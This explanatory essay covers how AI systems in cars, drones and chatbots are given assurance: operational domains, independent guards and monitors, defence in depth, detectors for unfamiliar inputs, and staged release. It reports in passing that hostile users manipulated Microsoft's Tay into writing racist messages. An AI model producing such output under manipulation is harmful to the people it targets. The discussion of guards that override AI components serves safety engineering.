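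Checking whether a system is within its permitted conditions is often easier than general out-of-distribution detection, because someone has already specified what to check for. A thermometer can rule out most snow without machine learning, and a satellite receiver can show whether a car is still in Spain. But these checks won't detect a condition nobody thought to exclude, such as low sun on wet cobblestones.

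A domain also lists conditions without specifying how often each occurs. Suppose dusk is part of the domain but makes up one test scene in 2,000. A model that always fails at dusk has a 22% chance of passing a test of 3,000 scenes. Someone who drives home at dusk every day would encounter the failure each time while staying inside the declared domain.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency addresses both problems in the 2024 edition of its guidance on machine learning by asking developers to define a domain for the model and compare their data with it. The data should be *complete*, meaning that they cover the whole domain, and *representative*, meaning that they contain each kind of input about as often as it occurs in operation, which keeps the density ratio close to 1. However, developers can check these properties only for the characteristics they have listed.

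ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when no part has failed, such as a camera model misreading a snowy street. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test and fix the known hazards, but they have to search for unknown ones through driving and simulation until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

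Testers can also estimate the domain from the system's behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) look for a set of situations that a car never leaves once it has started there, as long as disturbances stay within stated limits. The set must also exclude collisions and situations that inevitably lead to them.

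One of their examples is a car that follows another. A company might claim that its car is safe whenever the initial gap is more than 30 metres. The testers simulate many runs that start in this set of situations and check whether any run leaves it. If the starting situations are random, 3,000 runs without an exit would support the claim for all but about 0.1% of starts. If some runs leave the set, the testers look for a smaller one, such as gaps of more than 40 metres.

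Weng and colleagues show that some plausible ways of searching for a smaller domain can fail even with unlimited runs, and give a method that approaches the best domain as the number of runs grows. The result still depends on the stated limits, so if the simulated roads are only dry or wet, the estimated domain provides no evidence about ice.

### Guards and their blind spots

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, assume that AI components will sometimes fail in ways nobody can predict. They would base safety on a *guard*, a separate and usually simpler component that checks the AI during use and can override it. In their clearest example, a drone is safe as long as it stays within a certain airspace. Conventional navigation tracks its position, and conventional guidance turns it back at the boundary. The guard needs no machine learning,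 so it works even if the AI receives an input unlike anything in its data.

A pedestrian-braking system is much harder to guard. Once the guard has the pedestrian's position, it needs only the physics of braking to check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe. But if that position comes from the same camera model, the guard will also miss any pedestrian the model misses. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a guard of little use against errors in perception, however carefully engineers have verified its calculations.

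The company could instead give the guard its own radar and let it brake for any large object ahead. Such a guard might work in snow without having learned what snow looks like. But it may brake hard for harmless objects, and it doesn't cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing automatic brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions.

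Another option is *diversity*, adding a second AI system with different sensors or training data. If each system misses a pedestrian in one scene in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both fail in only one scene in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for every system. If both always fail on the same one in 20,000 scenes, they fail together 5,000 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. To show by testing that joint failures are as rare as one in 100 million, testers would need about 300 million scenes without one.

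Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless taxi. They doubt that any test set would have included such a scene, so a second AI system might well have failed too.

Combining several sensors can even cause failures. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" or "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path.

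For these reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *defence in depth*, which uses several layers of protection with different jobs. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a second system that intervenes when the plant approaches its limits, and a simple, highly reliable one that shuts it down. In a car, the main AI might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple guard would detect an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A cautious second AI could avoid the emergency stop by changing lanes earlier. Only the simple guard has to meet the safety target, while the second AI keeps emergency stops rare enough to tolerate.

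They also suggest restricting the guards themselves to narrow domains, which they call *micro-ODDs*. Radar with emergency braking may suit dense traffic, while a guard for motorways could look further ahead and reduce speed. A separate detector would recognise the conditions and select the matching guard. This detector must be very reliable, but its task is much simpler than understanding a whole street. In near-freezing temperatures, for instance, it could select a guard that keeps the car slow enough to stop on ice.

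### General-purpose models

A chatbot that answers questions about anything has no declared domain. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers normally identify hazards by considering what a system is for and where people will use it. With a general-purpose language model, they would have to consider every function and every setting. A guard would also need a definition of what it should prevent, and that definition is as hard to write for such a model as a property for formal verification.

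Developers can partly limit the range of inputs by building a narrower product on top of the model. A medical advice service does not need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its developer can block them. But people might ask an unlimited variety of medical questions, and one about an unusual combination of illnesses may lie outside the data even though the topic is permitted.

Automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs are not yet a good substitute. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. When detectors based on the model's confidence were set to accept 95% of familiar examples, they also accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these datasets poses the same task, so failing to flag its examples may do little harm, but the other poses a different task, pairing questions with sentences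 that may answer them.

Developers can still foresee some hazards by imagining an incompetent or malicious person in the model's place. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and within a day hostile users had taught it to write racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this.

Restricting what a general-purpose model can do is also easier than restricting what people ask it. If an assistant can read a customer's account but cannot make payments, no strange request can lead it to transfer money, provided the access controls work. Like the drone's boundary, this restriction does not depend on recognising unfamiliar inputs. However, it also blocks legitimate payments, and it does not prevent the assistant from giving bad advice.

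### Releasing a system in stages

Engineers can also limit how much use a system gets before there is evidence about it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a practice called *bootstrapping*. A type of aircraft may have to fly a billion hours without a catastrophic failure, but in its first year only a few aircraft will be in service, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. The manufacturer first has to justify confidence in that year, and experience from each year helps to justify confidence in the next.

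If engineers are already 95% sure that the design contains no faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure is enough to support the first 100,000 hours of service. Even under the least favourable assumptions about the remaining 5%, the chance of a failure in those 100,000 hours is below 4%. It would have been at most 5% without the test, so nearly all the confidence comes from the engineers' knowledge of the design.

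Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody can currently have such knowledge of a trained model. Without it, a test with no failures gives only about even odds that another run of the same length will have none, as in the earlier forecast for road scenes. Staged release therefore can't provide as much assurance for a trained model as it does for an aircraft, but it limits the harm. If a fault shows up while 100 cars are on the road, the company can correct it before it sells 100,000.

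Minor incidents can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. *Safety performance indicators* measure how often a system breaks a rule that is stricter than the safety requirement, such as a rule that a self-driving car must stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If the car comes too close 1,000 times as often as it hits someone, the company can expect its first warning after about a thousandth of the driving expected before a collision. A rise in such incidents may also show that conditions have changed since the test.

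The stages the company chooses determine what it can learn. A release that begins in one Norwegian city and runs from May to September could produce millions of road scenes without any snow. To learn about winter, the company would have to let a few cars drive in snow at low speed, with a trained driver ready to take over.
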